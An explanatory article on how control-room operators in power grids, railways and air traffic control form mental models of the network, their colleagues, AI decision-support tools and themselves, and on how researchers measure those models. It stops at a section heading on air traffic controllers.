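# Operators' mental models in AI-assisted control rooms: the network, colleagues, the AI and oneself

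## Control-room work and the four mental models

Control-room operators run networks that they cannot see directly. A grid operator, train dispatcher or air traffic controller watches measurements and forecasts on screens, and changes the network by remote switching, new routes or spoken instructions. To do this, operators depend on mental models, which are lasting internal representations of how something works. People use them to explain it and predict what it will do. Operators have mental models of the network, their colleagues, any AI that advises them, and themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out this division into four, which comes from AI4REALNET, a research project funded by the European Union and Switzerland. The AI now entering control rooms is mostly decision support software,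 which predicts, warns or recommends while a person still decides. Whether that person accepts good advice and rejects bad advice depends on what they already believe about the network, the other people involved, the software and their own judgement.

### What operators decide

A transmission system operator, such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, is a company that runs a high-voltage grid. Its control-room staff steer power flows, make room for maintenance and prevent congestion, which occurs when a flow exceeds what the grid can safely carry. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes grid operators as highly trained engineers whose work is more study and planning than set procedure. When they foresee a problem, they test remedies by hand in a simulator and choose among them largely from experience.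 They can reconnect lines so that power takes other paths, change the output of power stations (redispatch), trim consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a 2025 perspective paper from AI4REALNET by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, still describes the same manual search with few decision-support tools.

Much of this work follows the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits with everything in service and after the loss of any single element. An operator can therefore face an "overload" that exists only in a calculation of what would happen if some line failed. The inputs are line measurements, breaker positions, forecasts of generation and demand, maintenance schedules and market signals.

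Mussi and colleagues call the deadline minus the lead time of an action the last time to decide. If a line will pass its limit at 14:00, a power station that takes three hours to start needs its order by 11:00, whereas a switching action can wait until shortly before 14:00. Waiting helps because forecasts improve. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which senior and regional operators reasoned aloud about their decisions. The day before, operators have time but face diverging weather forecasts. Close to real time, they know what the problem is but have little time left to solve it. Koster and colleagues conclude that a tool should help operators explore a day ahead, assemble robust plans during the day, and settle on a single plan in real time. The study recorded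 operators' reasoning but did not measure their mental models.

Train dispatchers continually adjust a dense timetable. When delays, infrastructure defects or short-notice maintenance disrupt it, they change a train's speed, path or platform. According to Mussi and colleagues, dispatchers must decide within minutes after an accident or technical failure, but may have anywhere from minutes to a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. They work from live train positions, the timetable and rules about which trains take priority. Much of the difficulty is that local changes affect other parts of the network. For example, holding one train for a connection can delay others far away an hour later.

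Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors. A tactical controller handles the aircraft currently in a sector and keeps them apart by instructing pilots on heading, height and speed, using a radar picture, flight plans and the radio. These decisions take seconds or minutes. A supervisor decides when to split a busy sector between controllers and when to merge quiet ones. Supervisors can plan for a military exercise one or two hours ahead, but must decide within minutes when a controller falls ill. Their information is spread across several platforms, and Mussi and colleagues report that no tool integrates it. The number of aircraft that controllers can monitor is the main limit on airspace capacity, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out.

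The claim that the three jobs are similar is based on a joint workshop, where AI4REALNET's researchers compared scenarios with people from RTE, TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and NAV Portugal, an air traffic organisation. They found that all three jobs involve uncertain forecasts, conflicting aims, hard time limits and several people whose decisions interact. The consequences of an error are less alike. Railway signalling works independently of rescheduling, so a poor dispatching decision should cause a delay, not a collision. On the grid, if nobody relieves an overloaded line in time, it disconnects automatically and its power shifts to the remaining lines.

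### How far the AI tools have come

TenneT's GridOptions has reached a working control room. It looks for ways to relieve congestion by reconfiguring substations, where lines meet at heavy conductors called busbars. Opening the switch that couples two busbars splits one electrical node into two, which changes how power flows through the grid. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine controllable substations in one part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Operators there check the next day's grid in the evening and can wait about an hour for results. The tool calculates power flows for the configurations it covers and offers about 20 to 30 day-long plans with different trade-offs, rather than a single recommendation.

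"AI" has a broad meaning here. The program samples many different weightings of the competing aims and, for each, finds the best path through a graph of possible grid states. None of the steps that Viebahn and colleagues describe involves a model trained on past data, so reading about the errors of neural networks would mislead an operator about this tool.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool in the control room with its whole user group, eight senior operators. All eight completed a guided series of 11 sub-tasks, four of them without any help. The study covered usability, workload, trust and task success, but not mental models. The researchers also recorded three operators working freely. These operators sometimes skipped the last screen, which shows the exact switching actions, because they already knew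 the actions. The researchers inferred from this behaviour that the operators had built up mental models through experience.

In April 2026 Koster and colleagues still described GridOptions as a deployed, one-way tool that informs operators and makes recommendations but that operators cannot steer. In newer TenneT research, *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) used real data from the Dutch grid to compute every best trade-off for a highly congested day in under three minutes, once the power-flow calculations were ready. The paper presents the method as a research result and does not compare it numerically with GridOptions. It is unclear how widely operators use GridOptions in late 2026 or how large the benefit is. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) repeats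 a claim from another source that even simple plans could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions in one passage as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, and in another as "one of the first". The weaker claim is safer. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States where tools of this general kind are partly developed and operational, and judged the technology to be at an early stage. Spencer Jones (2026) reported in *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* that AI4REALNET's own assistant, AINETUS, was available as open-source software by June 2026, though releasing the code is still some way from having operators use the tool on shift.

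DB InfraGO, which manages Germany's rail infrastructure, is rolling out an AI assistant for its dispatchers. The aim, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*, is a fully digital decision-making workflow for regulating trains on busy routes by 2027. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also mention an automatic dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn, described in 2022, which may be an earlier stage of the same tool. It is uncertain how many dispatchers use the assistant today.

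Project Bluebird in the UK is furthest from operational use. It is a partnership between NATS, the country's leading air traffic service, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The partners train and test AI agents in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes how qualified controllers assess the agents through a controller's display, in an assessment based partly on the basic course for NATS trainees. A live shadow trial, in which agents would process real traffic while human controllers stayed in charge, was still an aim in January 2026, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026). "Decision support" describes these agents only loosely, because the project is exploring higher levels of automation in which software would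 do part of the controller's job.

### Mental models and situation awareness

Situation awareness is a person's current grasp of what is happening (perception), what it means (comprehension) and what will happen in the near future (projection). The three parts come from a definition that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in 1988 and that the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts.

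A grid operator who knows that opening a certain coupler sends more power over the northern line is using a mental model. Situation awareness is knowing that the coupler is open now, that the northern line is at 94% of its limit, and that the midday sun on the solar parks will push it over that limit. Mussi and colleagues make the same distinction for designers. An explanation of how a system works can build up a mental model, but information about what changes from moment to moment needs constant updating.

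Mental models are lasting, but they can change. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe them as simplified representations that people form from experience and keep revising. They also describe how revision fails: people filter new information through the model they already have, so they easily absorb facts that fit it and resist those that contradict it. This filter also directs attention, so a wrong mental model damages situation awareness. For example, an operator who believes that a line never overloads in winter will not look at it in January.

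The boundary between mental models and situation awareness blurs in places. Who does what in a control room used to be stable enough to belong in a mental model, but the National Academies observe that people must actively keep track of it where tasks pass back and forth between person and AI. Tiredness also crosses the boundary, because a useful self-model has to include both the lasting fact that night shifts make an operator slow to notice alarms and the passing fact that they are tired at four this morning. The distinction still matters for reading the evidence. Researchers have well-developed objective measures of situation awareness but find mental models much harder to measure, and a study of one does not settle questions about the other.

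### The four models

Leyli-abadi and colleagues define the mental model of the environment as knowledge of the system and how to control it. The model of the AI covers the assistant's capabilities and limitations. The model of the self is a person's awareness of their own strengths and weaknesses, and the model of human-human collaboration concerns how different people's decisions are connected.

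Mussi and colleagues describe the same four models with a different emphasis. Their self-model covers decision patterns and biases, which a person might learn from a record of their past choices. Their collaboration model covers how one's decisions affect the people who manage other areas of the network. Neither definition covers much of what those people know or intend, yet an operator has to judge that as well. A useful model of colleagues should therefore also include what they know, what they intend to do and what they will probably do next.

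The scheme is a conceptual framework, not a finding from tests of operators. Mussi and colleagues report no new data, and their workshop compared decisions, not the knowledge behind them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues apply their wider framework to GridOptions and conclude that the tool supports decision-making but does not directly address learning, trust or motivation. That is a design review, and it could not have shown the four models to be wrong. The agreement between the two papers adds little support because they come from one project and share many authors.

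The claim that the four models are distinct can be tested. If it is true, some operators should know their grid thoroughly but misjudge the AI, and training aimed at one model should leave the others mostly unchanged. If knowledge of the network and knowledge of the AI always rose and fell together, the division would be little more than a convenient list of topics. The list would still be useful, because it draws attention to things that a study of "trust in AI" would miss, such as an operator who understands the software perfectly but does not know what the neighbouring control room is about to do.

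Endsley divides the same subject into three parts, awareness of the task, of the agent and of the team, and does not name the operator's own self in any of them. The table compares AI4REALNET's scheme with two other accounts.

| Knowledge of | AI4REALNET | National Academies | Holstein and Satzger |
|---|---|---|---|
| the network or task | environment | task environment, including who is doing what at present | domain, including what the data stand for |
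| other people | human-human collaboration | teammate | no separate model |
| the AI | AI | teammate | how the AI turns inputs into recommendations, and when it is reliable |
| oneself | self | self-awareness | own abilities relative to those of the AI |

The National Academies' list describes situation models, which people update continually against a background of more stable mental models. The list applies to AI systems as well as to people, and its single heading "teammate" covers both colleagues and machines. This is a disagreement with AI4REALNET about whether knowing a person and knowing a program are the same kind of knowledge. An operator can ask a colleague what she intends and can expect her to have heard about this morning's outage. The operator can do neither with GridOptions.

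Holstein and Satzger start from research on human teams, which separates knowledge of the work from knowledge of the teamwork. Their account is also conceptual, and its propositions have yet to be tested. They illustrate it with an engineer whose AI flags a sudden temperature drop in a factory. She recognises the effect of open windows in winter, knows that the AI reacts only to the temperature pattern, and is confident enough to override it. The example includes no colleagues, which is a serious gap for a control room, where many decisions involve other people. However, their version is sharper than AI4REALNET's in one respect. An operator who knows she is weak at judging voltage problems still does not know whether to follow the software unless she also knows that it is better at them than she is.

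### One overload, four questions

Suppose an operator opens tomorrow's forecast one evening in a tool like GridOptions and looks first at the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed. Between eleven and three, one line would exceed its limit if a neighbouring line failed. The operator checks a detailed table to see which elements would be overloaded and by how much, then calls up alternatives. Plan A opens one coupler for the whole day and leaves the line at 98% of its limit after a failure. Plan B opens three couplers, switches twice and lowers this to 85%. The plans and numbers are invented, but the order of the steps follows what Viebahn and colleagues recorded with TenneT's operators.

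Plan B is safer if we consider only loading, but Groeneveld and colleagues list three other things that TenneT wants to keep low: the number of open couplers, the number of switching moments and the hours away from the normal configuration. Each switching action wears the equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error.

Operators use their model of the network to predict what an action will do to the grid. The operator has to see why opening the coupler relieves the line, where the power goes instead, and whether 98% loading leaves enough margin if the solar forecast turns out too low. The operator also has to consider voltages, stability and protection settings. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that these may not be in order even when their own fast, approximate calculation shows no overload. GridOptions runs a fuller power-flow calculation on the plans it finally shows, but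 the operator still needs to know what to look for in the results.

Operators use their model of colleagues to work out who else a plan depends on and whom it affects. They give switching directions by telephone and organise the work with people in the control room, in substations and at other companies. One person can talk to only so many of them at once. If Plan B includes a switch that nobody can operate remotely, someone has to be at the switch at the right time. During their own maintenance, the neighbouring operator may also be counting on the line to which the plan diverts power.

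An operator with a good model of the AI knows what the software takes into account. The first version of GridOptions considers only substation switching, in only nine substations, with at most three couplers open, so it will never propose redispatch, even when that would be sensible. It also uses forecasts and grid data from a certain hour, so its proposals don't reflect a phone call that came in afterwards. Operators' objections to proposed configurations can be quite specific. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators configurations, asked whether they would switch them and, if not, why, and turned the replies into constraints for the software. Until a program includes this kind of practical knowledge, the operator has to supply it.

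Operators use the self-model to decide how far to trust their own judgement in a particular case. An operator may lean towards Plan A because it is better, or because it resembles what worked last month. Marot and colleagues note that experts decide quickly and well by intuition, but that relying on it can make them overconfident and cause them to miss what is unusual. They also list anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one sees, which here would be the plan at the top of the table. An operator who knows they are prone to these errors can open the second plan before deciding, or ask a colleague to look.

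In the evening, the operator has time to rerun a simulation, ring the neighbouring control room, or wait for the morning forecast if the last time to decide allows. Koster and colleagues also sketch a real-time case for a future tool, in which an element has failed without warning and the operator confines the search to one region and gives the software less than five minutes. The operator faces the same four questions but has to answer them with whatever mental models they brought to the shift.

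## How researchers measure an operator's mental models

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say, how they answer questions, what they predict and what they do. Very different models can produce the same behaviour. An operator who opens a coupler to relieve a line may understand where the power will go instead, or may only remember that opening it worked last week. Researchers cannot tell which by watching her, but they might by asking her about a case she has never met.

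In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) sort the methods that researchers use with AI systems into four groups: interviews and open questions, explanations that participants give in their own way, structured tests such as asking for predictions, and tasks such as drawing the system or sorting cards. They argue that results are hard to compare because each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is. For example, a drawing and a prediction test could give different impressions of the same operator without either being wrong.

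### Questions during the task

Tests of situation awareness can also measure mental models, though only indirectly. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one such test, Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at moments that participants cannot predict and ask them what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. They then compare the answers with those of experts who had full knowledge of the situation.

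For *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers froze a flight simulator six times, for up to five minutes each, and asked 38 questions on paper. Participants had to turn to the right to write, so they could not see the flight displays. Their score was the number of correct answers. The freezes came at fixed points, after each part of a flying exam, so participants may have expected them.

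According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT questions should be clear, cover only what matters to the operator's awareness, and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. For example, a grid operator could be asked "Which line is closest to its limit?" but not "Is the grid in good shape?", which is too vague to mark.

Most such questions test situation awareness, but some also depend on the operator's model of the network. Suppose the researcher asks, "If the northern line fails now, which line will overload first?" To answer, the operator has to know how the power would redistribute, as well as remember the screen. If she remembers the current loadings correctly but gets this question wrong, her model of the network is probably at fault. If she gets the loadings wrong too, she may have missed a reading. Adding all the answers into one score,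 as the flight-simulator study did, hides this difference.

Researchers can write questions about colleagues in the same way, for example by asking what the neighbouring control room is about to switch. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen describe measures based on SAGAT for pilots, who also work in teams. Asking what the software will recommend next would test the operator's model of the AI. SAGAT covers the self-model only if the researcher also asks how sure the operator is of each answer.

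The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks operators questions one at a time while they keep working, because nobody can freeze a real grid or real air traffic. It records whether each answer is right and how long the operator takes to give it. Operators can put a question off until they have a moment. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that someone who is in on the study can ask the questions as part of the scenario. In a grid simulation, that person could play the neighbouring operator and phone to ask which line is out.

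The displays stay on, so the operator can look up the answer, which is why her response time matters. A quick answer suggests that she already knew it or knew exactly where to look. A slow answer is harder to interpret, since she may just have been busy.

SPAM can measure the same mental models as SAGAT, depending on the questions, and has the same difficulty distinguishing an operator with a wrong mental model from one who missed a reading. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* developed questions for controllers who manage an airport from a distance. It broke the job into steps, such as those for a departing aircraft, and marked whether each step required perceiving, understanding or predicting.

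Researchers have more evidence on the validity of SAGAT than of other measures of situation awareness, but they find it awkward to use. UC San Diego's reading list *Situational Awareness* summarises a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, that compared it with another method and argued for using SAGAT in team settings.

Judging operators by their results is a poor substitute for asking them questions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. An operator may do well on an easy case despite a poor grasp of it, or badly on a hard case that she understands. Performance is even weaker evidence of an operator's mental model, because inferring the model takes a further step beyond inferring situation awareness.

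### Asking operators to explain

In a think-aloud study, operators say what they are thinking as they work through a case. The researcher records this, divides it into statements and sorts them by subject. A researcher could do this with the sessions that Koster and colleagues held in TenneT's control room. The method can provide evidence about all four mental models. For example, "The neighbours will want that line tomorrow" reflects the operator's model of colleagues, and "I always go for the plan with fewer switches" reveals part of the operator's model of themselves.

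However, a think-aloud study captures only what people can put into words. Experts who decide by intuition may leave out the knowledge they use most, so leaving something out does not mean they don't know it. Talking also takes attention, and an air traffic controller who is speaking to pilots cannot narrate at the same time. Having people comment on a replay of the session avoids this problem, though they may give reasons they only thought of later.

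In a teach-back interview, the operator explains the system to the researcher as if to a new colleague, and has to fill in steps that an ordinary answer could skip. The method suits models of the network and the AI, but an operator can recite a manual and still fail to apply it on a night shift.

In concept mapping, the operator explains a system on paper. The researcher provides cards with terms such as "coupler", "solar forecast" and "recommended plan", and the operator arranges them, draws arrows between them and labels each arrow. The researcher then compares the map with an expert's or a colleague's. In a map of GridOptions, for example, an arrow from "past operator decisions" to "recommended plan" would be an error, because the tool's published method does not learn from past decisions.

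Maps work well for the network and the AI. Two colleagues' maps can also show whether they see the work the same way, but not whether either knows what the other will do next. A map doesn't show timing, and the choice of cards can suggest connections the operator would never have thought of. To score a map, researchers need a correct one to compare it with, which is hard to draw for a neural network that its own developers do not fully understand.

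### Asking what the AI will do

A prediction test is the most direct check on an operator's mental model of the AI. The researcher shows the operator a case, asks what the AI will recommend or whether it will be right, and then reveals what it did. After enough cases, the share of correct predictions shows how well the operator knows the AI.

If the software is right 95% of the time, someone who always predicts "right" will score 95% without knowing anything about its weaknesses. A useful test therefore needs many cases near the error boundary, the line between situations the AI handles correctly and those in which it fails. For the first version of GridOptions, the test could include days on which only redispatch would solve the problem, to see whether operators know that the tool won't propose it. Even such a test doesn't show whether operators know why the software fails. An operator may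 have noticed that it does badly on windy days without knowing the reason, and her predictions will fail if the cause changes.

The same procedure works for the model of the network. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, propose software that compares an operator's prediction of the network's state with what happened. It would show where flow, capacity or stability differed from the prediction, and whether the operator tends to be optimistic or pessimistic. Repeated errors would then be evidence about both the operator's model of the network and their self-model. The paper, from AI4REALNET, is conceptual and leaves testing to later studies.

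### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers ask people for a judgement and how confident they are in it, group the judgements by confidence, and calculate the share in each group that were right.

Suppose an operator makes 50 judgements at 90% confidence, such as "this line will stay below its limit until 14:00". If she is well calibrated, about 45 of them should be right. If only 35 are right, her accuracy is 70%, and the gap is

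90% − 70% = 20 percentage points.

She is overconfident on these judgements, and bad luck is unlikely to explain it. If the judgements were independent, someone whose true accuracy was 90% would get 35 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 attempts. With only ten judgements, getting seven right would leave the same 20-point gap, but someone with 90% accuracy would do that badly about 7% of the time. A single shift is therefore unlikely to provide enough judgements to rule out bad luck.

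Averaging over all judgements can hide the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose the same operator makes another 50 judgements at 60% confidence and gets 40 right. Her average confidence and her accuracy over all 100 judgements are both 75%, although she was 20 points overconfident in the first 50 and 20 points underconfident in the second 50. A well-calibrated operator may also still be unable to tell her good judgements from her bad ones. If she is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence does not help to decide which judgement to check.

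Calibration, or how well operators' confidence matches their accuracy, is the clearest measure of their models of themselves. It covers only part of those models, because it doesn't show whether operators know their habits or notice that they are tired. Researchers can measure operators' models of the AI in the same way, by asking "How sure are you that the software is right?" and comparing the answers with how often it is right.

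The method also requires someone to establish the correct answer. This is easy for a forecast of line loading but harder for a choice between two plans, because only one is carried out and researchers have to simulate the other.

### One method for three models

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, used a single method to estimate people's models of themselves, of another person and of an AI. They adapted item response theory, which researchers in education use to analyse tests. A raw score mixes how good a student is with how hard the questions were, and the theory separates the two by comparing many people's scores on many sets of questions. Its basic formula is

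x = f(a − d)

where x is the number of correct answers, a is the person's ability and d is the difficulty of the questions. Neither a nor d is visible, so researchers estimate both from the scores. The function f turns the difference into a score and allows for chance. In this study, each set had 12 questions. When ability equals difficulty, the formula gives a score of about 6, and when ability is one unit higher, about 9.

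Kelly and colleagues then applied the formula to guesses about scores. If x is a participant's guess at her own score, a becomes the ability she believes she has. Her guess at a partner's score likewise gives the ability she believes the partner has.

In January 2023, 203 crowd workers in the United States each answered 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an "AI system". Two-thirds of the participants then saw both true scores. The AI was one of several language models, and the researchers chose versions that matched the human partners' accuracy on each topic. Any difference in how participants judged the two kinds of partner therefore came mostly from their expectations.

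Without feedback, participants rated other people 0.8 points above themselves and the AI 3.0 points above themselves. Feedback corrected much of this error within four to six sets, and after that estimates changed slowly. After all 16 sets, participants still rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Feedback did little to correct their estimates of themselves. Participants with weak partners predicted similar scores for themselves and the partner, although the partner scored about three points lower.

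Participants learned that an AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its abilities to be more closely correlated across topics than a person's. When a weak AI did worse overall than they expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low.

Participants also seemed to form their models of another person and of the AI differently. Their model of another person was best explained by their starting from their own ability and adjusting it. Their model of the AI was explained slightly better by an account that left out their view of themselves. This second result is fragile, because the ranking of the two accounts reversed in the group without feedback. Still, the study gives AI4REALNET some support for separating the model of colleagues from the model of the AI, two models that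 the National Academies put under one heading.

The experiment did not measure a model of the environment, since d only represents how hard a set of questions is or seems. It measured how often people expected a partner to be right, but not whether they knew why the partner failed. Trivia players differ greatly from grid operators, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since early 2023. Kelly and colleagues call for studies of experts who work with an AI regularly.

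### Why trust and acceptance are not enough

Many studies of decision-support AI ask people how much they trust it, or count how often they accept its advice. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust software for reasons unrelated to when it fails. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them. Someone else may distrust it but have to use it anyway.

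An acceptance rate doesn't show whether an operator can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a tool gives 100 advisories, of which 80 are right. One operator accepts exactly those 80. Another can't tell which are right, and accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but only the first shows appropriate reliance, which means accepting good output and rejecting bad output.

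Researchers therefore have to score right and wrong advice separately. It also helps to record what people would have done alone, because otherwise an operator who already preferred Plan A will appear to be following the software when it recommends Plan A. In most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants took more than one step, for example deciding before seeing the advice and again afterward. Twenty of the studies used novices, so there is little evidence from people with expertise in the task.

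Appropriate reliance on the AI does not prove that an operator's mental model of it is accurate. She may reject a bad plan because she knows the grid well, even if she knows nothing about the AI that proposed it. To test her model of the AI separately, a researcher could ask her to predict the AI's errors before she sees its plan.

### What AI4REALNET's protocol measures

In 2020, Marot and colleagues noted that there was no standard way to test AI assistants. They pointed to studies of virtual assistants that had measured task performance, usability and human learning. These studies measured learning with questions and tests after each task.

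AI4REALNET has since written a protocol for evaluating its own tools. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a summary in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, says the protocol has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Another CORDIS entry, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, says it covers technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and human. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI recovers. On the human side, the project assesses trust, usability, workload, user experience and collaboration. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns that will produce the results.

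These descriptions do not show that the protocol covers all four mental models. They include no test of whether operators can predict the network's behaviour, a colleague's next action or the AI's errors, or whether operators' confidence matches their accuracy. The human-centred measures also include co-learning, which could involve testing what operators know about the network, but the summary does not describe how the project measures it. "Collaboration" might refer to colleagues or the AI, and a rating of how well people work together would not show what they know about each other.

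The project also has a Human Assessment Module, which, according to AI4REALNET, estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The self-model is what the operator believes about their own state, so a researcher could test part of it by asking operators how well they are coping and comparing their answers with the module's estimate, if the estimate is accurate.

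## How operators build a model of the network

An operator's model of the network covers its layout, its physical limits, how it usually behaves and what happens when someone acts on it. Much of this never appears on a screen. The most detailed record of what operators have to know for themselves comes from American railways. *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (Roth, Malsch and Multer, 2001) reports a cognitive task analysis, a study of the knowledge and decisions that a job requires. The researchers watched dispatchers for four days at an Amtrak centre in Boston, which mostly ran passenger trains, and for one day at a Conrail freight centre in Pittsburgh. They also interviewed three experienced Boston dispatchers for about two hours each. They inferred the dispatchers' mental models from what they said and did, and did not test whether the models were right.

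### What the screens leave out

The Boston displays showed which block of track a train was in, but a block could be 5 to 20 miles long. Dispatchers could not see where in the block the train was or whether it was moving. The track diagram was not to scale and left out some curves, platforms and street crossings. To estimate when a train would arrive, dispatchers combined speed limits and the train's length with undocumented knowledge, such as which drivers were good at making up time and how long passengers took to board from an icy platform.

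These facts also affect one another. Crossovers, where a train changes from one track to the next, had speed limits between 15 and 80 miles per hour, so a slow one normally delays the train. But if the train is about to stop at a station, it has to brake anyway, and the slow crossover adds no delay. A dispatcher who knew only the speed limits would wrongly reject a route that used one.

In one case that Roth and colleagues describe, a dispatcher sent a passenger train around a track car carrying engineers. He expected little delay and was right about the track, but he had not accounted for the passengers. Nobody had told them that the new route used a different platform, and they took so long to board that the train lost nine minutes. Another train that had to wait for it was also late.

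Newer displays may fill some of these gaps, but the analysis has remained in use. The Federal Railroad Administration drew on it again in a 2020 report about teamwork.

Operators also need to know how their instruments work. Mogford (1994), in *Mental Models and Situation Awareness in Air Traffic Control*, divides a controller's mental model into a domain model, which covers airspace, aircraft and procedures, and a device model, which covers the equipment. The Boston dispatchers needed a device model during a rainstorm. Water above the rails can trip the circuit that detects trains, so an empty track appears occupied and the dispatcher cannot clear the signals. A dispatcher who didn't know this would look for a train on the empty track.

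The grid's limits are harder to picture. Mussi and colleagues list limits on temperature, voltage and stability. Current heats a line and makes it expand, but this takes time, so a line can briefly carry more current than it can carry continuously. Operators also have to know which actions are available at the moment, since some equipment needs a pause between switches.

### Three lines and 240 megawatts

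Suppose three identical parallel lines are the only connection between two areas. Together they carry 240 megawatts (MW), and each has a limit of 110 MW. The power divides equally:

240 ÷ 3 = 80 MW per line.

Each line is at about 73% of its limit, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. If one line fails, the other two have to carry the same total:

240 ÷ 2 = 120 MW per line.

Both lines are now 10 MW over their limit. If nobody reduces their load in time, one will disconnect and leave all 240 MW on the last line, which will soon disconnect as well.

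To find this problem, an operator has to compare the total flow with the capacity that would remain after one line failed. That capacity is 2 × 110 = 220 MW, so the 240 MW transfer is 20 MW too high. Checking each line separately would miss this, because every line is well within its limit. Comparing the transfer with the sum of the limits would miss it too, because that sum is 330 MW.

The operator must foresee this before a line fails, because the flows shift almost at once when it does. The operator must then act within the time that the surviving lines can tolerate the extra heat. Switching may be quick enough to wait until a line fails, but if a power station needs hours to start, the operator must order it to start while all three lines are still working.

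Real parallel lines are often unequal. More power takes the path with the lower reactance, which is a line's opposition to changes in alternating current. If line A has half the reactance of B and C, it takes about half the power:

A = 120 MW, B = 60 MW, C = 60 MW.

Line A is now overloaded even with all three lines in service. Losing B would put 160 MW on A and 80 MW on C, while losing A would put 120 MW on both B and C. Knowing that one line might fail is no longer enough, because the result depends on which one.

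Software does these calculations for large grids. In North America, standards require transmission operators to assess the grid every 30 minutes, with a program that calculates the effect of possible failures. But an operator who doesn't understand how power redistributes will struggle to see why the program warns about a line at 73% of its limit, or to think of a remedy worth trying.

### Trying an action in the mind

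Mental simulation means running a mental model forward to see what an action would do. It is a central part of the recognition-primed decision model, a theory of how experts decide under pressure. According to the theory, an expert recognises a situation as familiar, thinks of an action that usually works and imagines carrying it out. If no problem comes to mind, the expert goes ahead without comparing a long list of alternatives.

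Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues (2010) applied this theory to the grid in *Naturalistic Decision Making for Power System Operators*. They analysed transcripts of conversations during a simulated training scenario and identified the mental models and mental simulations that operators used at different points. The transcripts are good evidence that operators were thinking ahead, but weaker evidence that their predictions were correct.

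Nobody can work out the flows in a large grid in their head, but operators can check their ideas in a simulator. They still need mental simulation to decide which few of the many possible actions to test. An operator with a poor mental model can spend the available time testing remedies that don't work, even with an accurate simulator.

Train dispatchers do more of the work in their heads. One dispatcher in the study by Roth and colleagues had to decide when to let a freight train through to a yard. He first considered whether it would get there before other trains needed the track. Then he imagined the switch at the yard sticking, which he thought happened about one time in five. He considered whether the back of the train would then block the next track, and whether he could get other trains around it. Another dispatcher let a maintenance foreman work on a long stretch of track partly because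 the foreman could move quickly to a siding. The dispatcher said, "You always leave yourself an out." Both dispatchers were asking a version of the N-1 question, although no rule required them to.

The time available changes how operators use their model. In the think-aloud sessions at TenneT, forecast uncertainty fell and time pressure rose as real time approached. Koster and colleagues used these sessions to develop three ways in which operators might work with a future tool. They do not report how many operators took part and have not yet tested the proposals with users.

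A day ahead, four forecasts might all predict congestion but disagree about where it will occur and how bad it will be. In the proposed design, the operator chooses two forecasts, asks for plans for each, and tests each set of plans against the other forecast. The operator needs a mental model that covers several possible versions of tomorrow's grid. The operator may well decide to wait. Later, as the forecasts begin to agree, the operator might notice that most of the effective plans configure one substation the same way. The operator keeps that configuration and asks the software for a second action to deal with the remaining congestion.

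In the real-time case, a line has already failed. The operator starts from the existing plans for that failure and checks whether the grid could survive another one. In the three-line example, the operator asks what would happen if one of the two overloaded lines also failed. Operators have little time to reinterpret the situation, so Koster and colleagues expect them to rely on intuition. A gap in their model of the network that they could have found and corrected the evening before is much more dangerous at this point.

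### The air traffic controller's picture

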